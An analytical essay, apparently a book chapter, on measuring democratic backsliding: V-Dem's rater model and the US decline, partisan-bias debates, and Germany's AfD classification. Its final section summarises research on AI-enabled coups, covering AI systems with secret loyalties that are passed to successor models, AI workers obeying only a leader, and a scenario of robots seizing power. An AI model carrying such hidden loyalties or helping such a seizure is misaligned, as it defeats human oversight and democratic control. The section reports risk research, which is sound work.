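V-Dem asks experts to answer questions that require judgement, such as whether a legislature investigates the president in practice, rather than whether it has the legal right to. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem chooses these experts. It tries to have at least five people answer each question about each country, and at least three of the five should normally be citizens or permanent residents. About 85 per cent are academics. People with close ties to a party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank are disqualified, but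 the rules do not mention how a prospective rater votes. V-Dem keeps the names secret because some governments might punish the raters. Outsiders can download each rater's anonymous answers, but they cannot find out who rated the United States.

Most questions offer a short scale. On political killings, for example, 4 means that there are none, 3 that there are a few isolated cases, and 2 that they happen occasionally. One rater's "occasionally" may be another's "a few isolated cases", so a simple average would penalise a country whose raters happened to be strict. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain what V-Dem does instead. Their model assumes that a country has a true position *z* on a continuous scale, that each rater perceives it with some error, and that each has her own cutoffs between one score and the next. The probability that she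 gives a particular score is

*P*(score) = *F*((*b* − *z*)/*σ*) − *F*((*a* − *z*)/*σ*)

where *a* and *b* are her lower and upper cutoffs for that score, *σ* is the size of her typical error and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. As with the roll-call scores for members of Congress, a computer has to infer all the hidden quantities from the answers. Raters with a large *σ* have less influence on the result.

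If all raters judged only their own countries, V-Dem could not tell whether a low score came from a strict rater or a worse country. It therefore has about 12 per cent of its experts rate other countries as well, and it invites every expert to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries.

Suppose Ana rates country X and Ben rates country Y on how well the legislature investigates the executive. Ana gives X a 2 and Ben gives Y a 3. Both then read a vignette about a legislature that opens inquiries but drops some of them when the president objects. Ana gives it a 2 and Ben gives it a 3. They have read identical words, so the difference must come from them. If the vignette's true position is 0.5, their cutoffs might look like this:

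| Score | Positions for which Ana gives it | Positions for which Ben gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Ana's 2 for X and Ben's 3 for Y both place the country between 0 and 1. The two countries may be equally good, and X may have looked worse only because Ana is strict. If Ben had also given the vignette a 2, his cutoffs would have matched hers, and his 3 would have placed Y between 1 and 2, above X. V-Dem can learn little about a rater's cutoffs from a single vignette, so it writes several for different points on the scale.

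Vignettes cannot correct every kind of bias. Suppose Ana uses these cutoffs for Democratic presidents but raises them all by one for Republicans. The vignette mentions no country, year or party, so she rates it with her usual cutoffs, and her harsher ratings of Republicans appear in the model's estimates as a real decline. The same thing happens if all raters gradually become stricter, because the model uses one set of cutoffs per rater for all years.

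### The American scores

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index runs from 0 to 1. It combines the Electoral Democracy index, *P*, which covers elections, voting rights and freedom of speech and association, with a measure, *L*, of how well courts, legislatures and the law restrain the government:

*D* = 0.25*P*^1.585 + 0.25*L* + 0.5*P*^1.585*L*

The American score on this index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Under the model, there is a 68 per cent probability that the true 2025 value is between 0.51 and 0.62. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*, the country dropped from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. The electoral index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with a range of 0.69 to 0.79. These rounded figures imply that *L* fell from about 0.89 to 0.74. The combined index fell by more than either part because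 its last term multiplies them, so a fall in one also reduces the other's contribution.

This was the largest one-year fall in the American scores, which go back to 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores in the data show a larger fall, and the largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The steepest American declines were on questions about whether Congress and other bodies investigate the executive, whether the government tries to censor the media, and whether academics and artists can express themselves freely. Staffan Lindberg, one of V-Dem's principal investigators, also accused the administration of politicising the civil service and intimidating judges.

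The questions about how officials run elections hardly affected the result. V-Dem scores them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still use its assessment of the 2024 election.

Other organisations recorded a much smaller decline. The table draws on the Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026).

| Rating | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
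|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy index (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 94 | 89 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0–10) | 8.18 | 7.98 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since the 1970s, took 3 points off a score of 84. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research business, took 0.2 off a score of 7.85. Part of the gap between these drops and V-Dem's 24 per cent is because Freedom House adds up points, so a low score for courts does not reduce the points for free elections. Someone who quotes only V-Dem's figure gives the most alarming of the three. Freedom House also took five points off the American score while Obama was president.

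Later ratings in 2026 were no better. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, found that the United States had declined on nearly half of 30 indicators, according to WVIA's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026). Freedom House rated one area as stable, five as under pressure and two as causing serious concern in its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to October.

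### Bright Line Watch's surveys

Bright Line Watch, the group of political scientists behind one of the candidate experiments described earlier, studies only the United States in detail, but does so several times a year. It emails political science faculty across the country and asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 568 of them responded in July 2026. The polling company YouGov asked the same question of a sample of 2,750 adults, weighted to represent the public.

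The experts' average rating was 67 in November 2024, shortly after Trump's second victory. It fell to 55 in February 2025 and to 53 in April, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. It recovered to 58 around the new year, slipped to 57 in February and March 2026, and reached 60 in July. The July rating is statistically indistinguishable from the low of Trump's first term, 61 in October 2020. For comparison, experts have given Mexico 60, Britain 83, an imaginary illiberal democracy 47 and an imaginary strong democracy 93.

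According to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*, nearly all the experts in the surveys before July saw a threat to democracy in Trump's instruction to his attorney general to prosecute his opponents, the closure of the FBI's public corruption unit and the pardons for January 6 rioters. In July, nine in ten also considered *Trump v. Slaughter* a threat. That Supreme Court decision lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But large majorities thought other rulings had helped democracy, including one that upheld birthright citizenship and one that let states count postal votes arriving after election day.

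The experts also predicted that they would rate the country 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. They therefore see most of the danger as coming from Trump and his chosen successors rather than from Republicans in general, a distinction that can't be seen in a single score for the whole country.

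### V-Dem's old data on the parties

V-Dem has also rated the parties, in a separate survey that Coppedge and colleagues date to 2019 and 2020. Experts judged how committed each party's leaders were to free elections and whether they demonised opponents, respected minority rights and rejected political violence. V-Dem combined the answers into an index of anti-pluralism. The Republican Party's score had risen steeply since the start of the century, especially around Trump's first campaign, and had moved close to those of the ruling parties in Hungary and Turkey. The Democratic Party's score was low and had changed little.

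Unlike roll-call scores, which measure ideology, these data concern democratic conduct. But they stop before the 2020 election, so they cannot reflect Trump's attempt to overturn it or anything either party has done since. V-Dem does not repeat this survey every year. It is good evidence that experts thought the Republicans were changing before January 2021, but poor evidence about the parties in 2026. Partisan feeling could also distort these answers more easily than the country ratings, because each rater had to judge a party by name.

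### Is the decline in the raters' minds?

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised the best-known objection to expert ratings in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked for signs of worldwide decline in facts that can be recorded with little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were dismantling democracy, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But ruling parties had lost at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk. Constitutional limits on executives had held steady or tightened slightly, and leaders were evading term limits no more often than before. Governments had jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists had been killed for their work.

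Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap between these facts and the expert scores. Leaders might be using subtler methods that don't show up in such facts, or news coverage of democratic decline might have made experts stricter. They thought the second explained at least some of the gap, and noted that V-Dem's model assumes that raters' standards stay constant. They did not deny that democracy had declined in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela.

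Carl Henrik Knutsen, Lindberg and other V-Dem scholars replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. A government can intimidate judges and broadcasters for years before it loses or steals an election. Countable facts also contain errors, and someone has to decide which to count. The V-Dem scholars found no convincing sign that experts had raised their standards. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House likewise attributed the disagreement to the narrower range of indicators that Little and Meng had used.

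Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to settle the matter by using easily observed facts to predict what the expert scores should have been. They found some backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the published scores suggested. This partly supports Little and Meng, and it carries extra weight because two of the researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, helped to build V-Dem. The two sides also disagreed less than their language implied. V-Dem's worldwide average had barely fallen when Little and Meng wrote, and V-Dem's most dramatic claims came from weighting countries by population, which gives India a very large influence.

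None of this settles the American case, because a steady world average is compatible with a sharp fall in one country. The assessment of the United States also depends heavily on which facts are counted. Judged by turnover, it looks very healthy, since the president's party lost the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024. But Little and Meng also require losers to accept the result, and Trump did not do so in 2020. Neither fact is evidence of how he has governed since January 2025, when most of the decline recorded by V-Dem occurred.

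In December 2025 Bright Line Watch launched an index on the forecasting website Metaculus that falls between counting facts and asking for opinions. It lists specific events and defines in advance what would count as each one. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened. One was a senior military leader joining an election campaign within months of leaving active duty. Nancy Lacore, a retired vice admiral running for Congress as a Democrat, met that description, so the index counted a threat from Trump's opponents under the same rule it would have applied to his allies. But four of the 11 events had already happened when the index opened, so its designers knew that the Trump administration would fail some of their tests.

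### Do the raters favour Democrats?

Little and Meng worried that experts' pessimism might bias their ratings, while many Republicans suspect partisan bias. American political scientists lean Democratic, and V-Dem's rule against using party officials as raters doesn't change that.

In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, most of whom work with Bright Line Watch, looked for bias in their own surveys of experts. Experts who often took part were no more pessimistic than those who rarely did. In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly gave it 66, while those who did not use Twitter gave it 65. The researchers also worked with Little and Meng on questions about V-Dem. In 2023, experts whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries gave 12 of 13 countries higher ratings than the other experts did.

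These comparisons make it less likely that an alarmed minority produces the scores but, as the researchers said, the comparisons cannot show whether the whole profession shares a bias.

Experts have usually rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public does. But in July 2026 their average rating of 60 was almost the same as the Republican public's 59, while Democrats gave 50. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reported a 15-point gap between the two parties' voters in September 2025, the widest since 2017.

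People who give democracy similar overall scores can still disagree about where the problems lie. When Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared opinions on 30 democratic principles, the experts' answers closely matched those of Democratic voters, with a correlation of about 0.80, and matched those of Republicans much less closely. This could mean that experts think like Democrats, or that Republicans are wrong about some facts. In July 2026, 81 per cent of experts, 62 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans said that American elections were free of pervasive fraud. Court rulings and recounts support the experts, so their disagreement with Republicans on that question is not evidence of bias.

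On other questions, the experts' answers depend on a view of democracy that conservatives can reasonably reject. Many conservatives approve of the *Slaughter* decision and think it made government more democratic, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an independent agency. V-Dem recognises a majoritarian idea of democracy, in which the majority must be able to carry out its will, but has not found a defensible way to measure it fully. Its liberal index gives higher scores to countries that limit the executive, so a president who removes those limits lowers the country's score even if most voters asked him to remove them.

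Bright Line Watch's experts also strongly support statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and a plan to choose presidents by national popular vote. Both changes would probably help Democrats. But the experts reject adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea popular on the left. They also tend to overestimate the chances of harmful events in their forecasts, and Bright Line Watch now publishes corrected forecasts beside the raw ones. The same pessimism may well affect their ratings of present conditions.

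The ratings have often moved in ways a partisan would not choose, which is the best evidence that they are not simply partisan. The experts' score rose by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026, with Trump still in office. V-Dem's index fell from 0.79 to 0.75 in Biden's last year, and Freedom House gave the country 83 in the last year of Trump's first term and in each of Biden's first three years. V-Dem's 2026 report also added Britain to its list of countries becoming less democratic, as Democracy Without Borders noted. Britain had a Labour government, although such a trend can begin under an earlier government.

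Surveys of other professions help only a little. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a poll of federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors who thought the rule of law was at its weakest in at least a decade. It was the first survey of its kind, so respondents were presumably comparing the present with earlier years from memory, which can be unreliable. In July 2026, for example, Democrats rated American democracy in 2017 at 63, although Democrats surveyed at the time had rated it at 56.

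Bright Line Watch does not ask its experts which party they support, so nobody can use its data to compare conservative raters with liberal ones. Asking would be an easy improvement if enough conservatives took part. A better test would be to give every expert the same act to rate, such as a president firing an inspector general, and randomly attribute it to a Democrat or a Republican. If the ratings differed, V-Dem and Bright Line Watch would know how much of the decline in their ratings to distrust.

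### How people received the ratings

People who already opposed Trump welcomed the ratings as confirmation of their views. The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, wrote that the ratings proved his critics "aren't just crazy liberal partisans", and summarised Freedom House's careful criticism as a polite way of calling him a "corrupt dictatorial madman". *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, published on the conservative website Liberty Nation, drew the opposite conclusion from Bright Line Watch's figures. Neither reaction shows that the ratings changed anyone's mind.

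Governments that score badly also question the raters' right to judge them. In 2021, after V-Dem had reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy", the country's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, dismissed such critics as self-appointed custodians of the world. Rating every country by the same method did not answer his objection, which was to the raters themselves. An American who distrusts universities can object to Bright Line Watch on the same grounds. Like the suspicious listeners in the example about Nature's endorsement, such a person expects a bad score whatever the president does, and so learns little from one.

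The raters make his suspicion easier to sustain when they add rhetoric to their scores. The cover of the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) shows a tattered American flag with "S.O.S." painted across the stripes. Stelter's (2026) CNN story opened with the report's statement that the speed at which American democracy "is currently dismantled is unprecedented in modern history". International IDEA said in its report that Trump had used his power for personal goals and retaliation. These conclusions may be fair, and candor can require stating them. But they are interpretations that the scores alone cannot prove, and a reader who rejects them may dismiss the scores too.

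V-Dem's steering committee published a separate statement about the same data. It gives the scores, the margins of error and the questions on which the country declined, and it explains why the election questions could not yet have changed. It does not mention Trump, though readers would know he was president in 2025. A Republican member of Congress could read it and consider whether his own committee had investigated the executive branch as it should.

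## Germany's classification of the AfD

Germany has a state agency that identifies parties that threaten democracy. Unlike V-Dem's raters, who have no power over the governments or parties of the countries they score, the agency may recruit informants inside parties it considers a threat. The constitution also requires the state to stay neutral between parties. Officials have struggled to guard against threats and stay neutral when dealing with Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which began in 2013 as a party against the euro and is now best known for opposing immigration. It won 21 per cent of the vote in February 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *Entire AfD party is definitely right wing extremist says German constitution watchdog* (2025), and became the second-largest group in parliament.

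### Article 21 and militant democracy

Germany's constitution contains legal defences against parties that would abolish democracy, an approach lawyers call militant democracy. The exiled German lawyer Karl Loewenstein popularised the term in 1937, after the Nazis had used elections and free speech to destroy both.

Article 21 of the constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees the freedom to form parties. It also declares a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour are directed at undermining or abolishing the "free democratic basic order", or at endangering the country's existence. The Federal Constitutional Court takes that order to consist of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The federal government or either legislative body, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, may apply for a ban, but only the court can impose one. It has banned two parties, a successor to the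 Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026).

In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the neo-Nazi NPD. The judges found its aims unconstitutional but thought the party too weak to have any chance of achieving them. The court can therefore ban a party only once it has enough support to be dangerous, when a ban would also anger the most voters.

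The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, the domestic intelligence agency, can act much earlier. It reports to the interior minister, and each of the 16 states has a counterpart. The agency uses three grades of classification.

| Grade | Evidence required | What the agency may do |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | Initial indications of anti-constitutional aims | Study public material |
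| Suspected case | Strong indications | Use covert surveillance and paid informants |
| Confirmed extremist | Certainty | Use the same methods more intensively |

This scale lets officials act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do less harm. Reading a party's speeches without good cause does little damage, but a mistaken ban would deprive millions of people of their representatives.

A party given the highest classification keeps its seats and can still stand for election. International IDEA's *Authorities classify the AfD party as ‘right-wing extremist’* (2025) lists the loss of state funding among the possible consequences for the AfD, but the Constitutional Court would have to order this loss in a separate case.

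### Merkel's remarks on Thuringia

On 5 February 2020, the parliament of the eastern state of Thuringia elected a premier. Bodo Ramelow, of the left-wing party Die Linke, had the support of three parties but no majority. In the third round the liberal FDP put forward Thomas Kemmerich, who beat Ramelow by 45 votes to 44. The AfD's candidate received no votes in that round, so its members had presumably switched to Kemmerich. Members of Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) had apparently voted for him too.

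Merkel was on a state visit to South Africa. The next day, she opened a press conference with its president by commenting on Thuringia. She said that she and the CDU believed nobody should win a majority with the AfD's help, called the vote "unforgivable" and said the result had to be undone. "It was a bad day for democracy," she added. The government published her words on its websites, and Kemmerich resigned within days.

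The AfD sued, and in June 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to three that Merkel had violated the party's right to equal opportunities. The court's summary, *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022), explains that public officeholders must be neutral between parties, even outside election campaigns, because voters should shape the state's will without the state shaping theirs. A chancellor may still campaign for her party, but not with the authority or resources of her office.

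The judges then asked whether Merkel had spoken as chancellor or as a CDU politician. She was standing in front of national flags at a government event that she attended only because she was chancellor. She could have said that she was speaking as a party politician, but she did not. The judges also thought she went beyond criticizing her own party, because her words implied that any majority involving the AfD harms democracy.

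The government argued that her remarks were needed to protect its stability and Germany's reputation abroad. The judges accepted that either aim could justify taking sides, but found no sign that the remarks had been necessary. The CDU's leader had already condemned the vote, the parties in the federal coalition had agreed to meet, and there was no evidence that foreign governments had lost confidence in Germany.

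Justice Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented because she thought this misunderstood what governments do. She argued that ministers make political choices all the time, and that citizens know they belong to parties and expect only limited neutrality from them. She thought a false appearance of neutrality might mislead voters. She would have banned ministers from spending public money on party campaigns, but would not have had judges examine the content of their political statements. She still wanted factual information from ministries to be accurate and restrained, because providing it is administrative work.

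Her objection has some merit, since Merkel could lawfully have said the same thing at a CDU meeting that evening and newspapers would have printed it. But the majority's rule also protects the AfD's opponents. If the AfD ever led the federal government, its chancellor could not lawfully use an official website to call the Greens a danger to democracy. The rule is weakly enforced, though, since the court could only declare that Merkel had broken it, and by then she had left office.

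Two earlier cases show that whether a minister may criticise the AfD depends heavily on the setting. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) ruled against the education ministry over a press release headed "Red Card for the AfD", and said that ministers have no "right to counter-attack" when a party defames them. In *The publication of an interview on the website of the Federal Ministry* (2020), the court allowed an interior minister to criticise the AfD in an interview but not to post the interview on his ministry's website.

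The duty of neutrality has an exception that matters a great deal for the intelligence agency. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* (2022), the full text of the Merkel ruling, says that the government must also defend the constitution, and that this "obliges it to deal with anti-constitutional political parties". The government may publicly call a party anti-constitutional unless the assessment is arbitrary and rests on irrelevant considerations. Merkel could not use this exception because nothing in her remarks suggested that she was defending the constitution against a threat. A minister who accuses a party of wanting to abolish democracy, and gives good evidence, may therefore be less likely to breach the duty of neutrality than one who merely calls the party's influence a bad day for democracy.

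### The evidence against the AfD

The agency had been raising the AfD's classification for years. In January 2019 its president announced that the party was a test case, according to a later judgment published by Justiz NRW, a state justice portal. He classed the party's youth organisation and a radical faction around the Thuringian leader Björn Höcke as suspected cases. The whole party later became a suspected case, and a higher court upheld that classification in May 2024.

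On 2 May 2025 the agency announced that it had moved the AfD to the top grade. It argued that the party mainly defines the German people by shared ancestry. Under German law, a woman with Turkish grandparents and a German passport is as German as anyone else. In the agency's view, the AfD violates the human dignity of such citizens by treating them as less than full members of the nation. The agency also said that this idea lay behind continual agitation against migrants and Muslims, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), a press release from the administrative court in Cologne.

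The AfD says that it respects the constitution. In 2021, its leaders signed a declaration that the German people consists of all German citizens, whatever their ancestry. The agency gave more weight to the party's other statements.

The agency's report ran to more than 1,000 pages and drew on statements and activities by AfD politicians (Deutschlandfunk, *Bundesinnenministerium lässt Verfassungsschutz-Gutachten zur AfD prüfen*, 2026). All of the evidence was public, so anyone with the report could check the quotations. But the agency kept the report secret, and voters had to trust its conclusion until news organisations published the text.

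Democracy raters such as Freedom House and V-Dem can judge what the Trump administration has done in office. The AfD has never governed Germany, so the agency has to predict from the party's statements how it would use power. Politicians sometimes say things they would never act on, and a party that knows it is under surveillance may also hide its real plans.

### What the courts have decided so far

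The AfD sued on 5 May 2025, three days after the announcement. The agency then promised not to publicly call the party confirmed extremist until a court had ruled on the AfD's request for an interim order.

On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court largely sided with the AfD. It barred the agency from using or announcing the top grade until the court decided the main case. The judges were sufficiently certain that some people within the AfD were working against the constitutional order. But they did not think these efforts shaped the party strongly enough to make its overall tendency anti-constitutional.

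The judges gave an example from the AfD's 2025 election programme, which called for bans on minarets, the call to prayer, and headscarves in public institutions. junge Welt's *AfD gewinnt in Eilverfahren um Einstufung als »rechtsextrem«*, a news agency report in a left-wing daily, quotes the court as saying that these demands affect the human dignity of Muslims because they would put one religious group under special prohibitions. The judges considered the demands anti-constitutional, but they did not think the agency had yet proved that an AfD government would go further and make German Muslims second-class citizens. They also pointed out that the agency had offered no secret intelligence about hidden plans.

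The agency could look for such evidence, since it may use informants even when a party is only a suspected case. But informants can ruin a later application to ban the party. An application to ban the NPD failed in 2003 because the state had so many informants in the party's leadership that some judges doubted whether the party's statements were its own.

The interior ministry decided not to appeal the interim order. Volksstimme's *Keine Beschwerde gegen AfD-Entscheidung im Eilverfahren* suggests that the main case will probably depend on whether the agency produces more evidence. The court plans to start hearing that case on 10 March 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026), and the losing side can appeal. Until then the AfD remains classified as a suspected case. Because that classification already allows the agency to spy on the party, the lawsuit is largely about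 whether the state may publicly call it extremist.

Judges elsewhere have been more willing to accept a top classification. In October 2026 the higher administrative court in Lüneburg let Lower Saxony keep the state's AfD branch in the highest category while the lawsuit over the classification continues. taz's *Niedersachsens AfD bleibt rechtsextrem* reports that the judges found an ethnic idea of the nation "paired with racism" and systematic contempt for Germans from immigrant families. The two rulings concern different organisations and different evidence, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that even when courts agree on the legal test, a party can be unsure how they will rule.

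The Lüneburg judges also counted as evidence the branch's sweeping attacks on state institutions and other parties, and its claims that the government ignores the law and judges lack independence. This is weaker evidence than the treatment of German Muslims, because an honest opposition party may need to make the same claims, and many of Trump's critics make them about the United States. The state should rely on such statements only when a party uses them to reject democratic institutions themselves.

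### Can a minister's agency be neutral?

The AfD's main complaint is that the agency judging it works under an interior minister whose party competes with the AfD for votes. In a leaflet, the AfD (2025) calls the surveillance unlawful interference in party competition. It also alleges a double standard, because the agency no longer watches the whole of Die Linke even though, the AfD says, leading figures in that party want to overcome "the system".

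The timing of the announcement strengthened this complaint, because Nancy Faeser, the Social Democratic (SPD) interior minister, was due to leave office four days later. She said politics had not influenced the report. After the Cologne ruling, a spokesman for her successor's ministry said that no expert review had taken place when she made the classification public, according to junge Welt's *AfD* (2026), and the ministry ordered a closer examination of the report. Faeser's haste looks bad, but it is poor evidence that she shaped the conclusion, because a longer review in the ministry would have given a politician more opportunity to change it.

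Her successor, the Bavarian conservative Alexander Dobrindt, later promoted the official who had led the agency when it wrote the report, as the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit noted in *Verfassungsschutz gibt im Eilverfahren gegen die AfD auf*. The promotion makes it harder to see the classification as a purely left-wing project, but it does not answer the AfD's objection, since Dobrindt's party also competes with the AfD.

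The agency has also watched the left. It spent years collecting information on Ramelow, who later lost the 2020 Thuringian vote, until the Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that this had violated his rights. This counts against the charge that the agency pursues only the right, though it also shows that the agency has overstepped.

Court review is a better answer to the AfD than assurances of good faith. The party has won some of its cases. In 2019, the Cologne court stopped the agency from publicly calling the party a test case, and it later made the agency wait about a year before announcing that the party was a suspected case, as BRF reported. The court allowed that classification in 2022 but blocked the next one in an interim ruling in 2026. For that ruling, the judges drew on more than 7,000 pages of files and gave 55 pages of reasons.

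The selection of these judges is partly political. Members of the Constitutional Court, for example, need a two-thirds majority in one of the legislative bodies, and the older parties have divided the nominations between them. An AfD voter can reasonably point out that his party has had no say. Still, it is hard to call a court that repeatedly rules for the AfD a tool of the party's rivals.

Published criteria also help, because the grades and the definition of the constitutional order apply to every party, and the Constitutional Court developed much of that definition long before the AfD existed. The criteria are close to a conduct standard, but "overall tendency" leaves the agency considerable discretion. It would be fairer if the agency had to publish its evidence with its verdict. In Brandenburg, the AfD dropped its request for an interim order so that officials would release their reasons,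 according to Volksstimme's *Brandenburgs AfD will Stopp der Einstufung als rechtsextrem*.

Americans who object to the IRS investigating left-wing groups under Trump should take the AfD's complaint seriously. In both countries, officials who answer to the government are investigating its opponents and say they are only following the evidence. The AfD has at least known about its classification and been able to challenge it in court.

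### The effect on voters

Nobody seems to have measured whether the classification won or lost the AfD any votes. OSW's *Germany counterintelligence designates AfD extremist party* (2025), a commentary from a Polish research institute, noted that the AfD was already leading the polls when it was classified, so the classification cannot have caused that lead.

Comparing polls from before and after May 2025 would reveal little about the label's effect on support for the AfD. A new chancellor took office the same week, the agency soon stopped using the label in public, and many voters had known for years that the agency suspected the party. In Thuringia, where the state agency had put the AfD branch in its most serious category in 2021, the party's vote share rose from 23.4 per cent in 2019 to 32.8 per cent in 2024. The label did not stop the party from growing there, but inflation, immigration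 and an unpopular federal government could have helped it, and it might have grown faster or slower without the label.

A researcher could learn more by telling a random half of a survey sample about the classification, as Zhang did with Nature's endorsement, and then asking everyone in the sample how much they trust the AfD and the agency. If the news lowered AfD supporters' trust in the agency but not in the party, the warning would have failed with the people it was most important to reach.

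The best-known polls measure support for banning the AfD. In an INSA survey from late May 2026, cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban, 38 per cent supported one and 15 per cent were undecided. This does not show how many of them believed the agency, because someone can think a party is extremist and still want to defeat it in elections.

Pressure for a ban case has grown anyway. In August 2026 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius of the SPD, and Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, called for a court review. They did not expect a ban on the whole party, n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reported. By November a petition for a review had more than a million signatures, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* (2026). A ban would leave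 AfD voters without the party they chose, but the AfD could claim that the highest court had cleared it if the case failed.

### Many rivals instead of one

Calling a party a threat to democracy is less partisan in Germany than in the United States in one respect. Only one other party can realistically win in the United States, so warning voters about Trump helps the Democrats, even unintentionally. Germans who turn away from the AfD can choose the CDU, the SPD, the Greens, Die Linke or a smaller party, and these disagree about taxes, immigration and much else. Voters can therefore heed the agency's warning without having to support one particular rival.

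The AfD's rivals do not benefit equally, however. The other parties refuse to govern with it, a policy Germans call the firewall. Euronews' *Verwaltungsgericht stoppt AfD-Einstufung als rechtsextrem vorerst* (2026) notes that the classification has influenced the debate over this policy. After the 2025 election, the CDU and its Bavarian sister party had 208 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the AfD 152 and the SPD 120. With the AfD ruled out, only the SPD had enough seats to give the conservatives a majority by itself, so it had a strong position in the coalition talks despite its worst result since the war. A conservative voter who wanted stricter immigration rules could fairly say that the firewall had helped the left.

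The AfD is also in opposition, unlike Trump's Republicans, so the federal agency that monitors it answers to other parties. In December 2026, Tageblatt reported that Ulrich Siegmund might become the first AfD premier of a German state, Saxony-Anhalt. The state's intelligence service, which classes the AfD branch there as confirmed extremist, is part of the interior ministry. If Siegmund wins, an AfD minister could soon be in charge of the service, and the other parties would have the same reason to distrust it as the AfD has now.

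## Researchers who warn of AI-enabled power grabs

Researchers who study AI-enabled entrenchment have to predict how leaders would use AI systems that mostly do not exist yet, whereas German officials had to use AfD politicians' statements to predict how the party would govern. Some researchers describe the danger in detail without naming any politician, while a few legal scholars name the American presidency and occasionally Donald Trump.

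The field is so small that one person's political remarks could affect how officials see everyone in it. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI. In September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million.

### Forethought warns about roles

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is one of the most detailed warnings. It covers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson and his colleagues note that many researchers and executives thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The paper describes three ways it could help a few people seize a country, even an established democracy.

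One concern is that leaders could have AI workers that obey only them. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces its soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders, and the developers train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. He might not need many robots. 80,000 Hours points out that 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

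AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do his company's research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although for now this deception is crude and easy to detect. Forethought thinks company leaders are the most likely to do this because they control how the systems are built.

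The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Companies and governments have good reasons to restrict a system that can design weapons or break into computers, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an exemption. Either could then ask the system how to win elections, exploit loopholes in the constitution or take over the army's robots.

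These dangers reinforce each other. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them make everything they design, including weapons, secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

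In their main text, Davidson and his co-authors warn about heads of state, AI executives and military officials, but name no sitting politician. They point out that the United States leads in AI, so a coup there could give its leaders control over much of the world. A president or head of state also gains or seizes power in four of their eight invented scenarios. An American reader can easily guess that the presidency worries them, but they don't help the reader decide whether the current president is more dangerous than anyone else.

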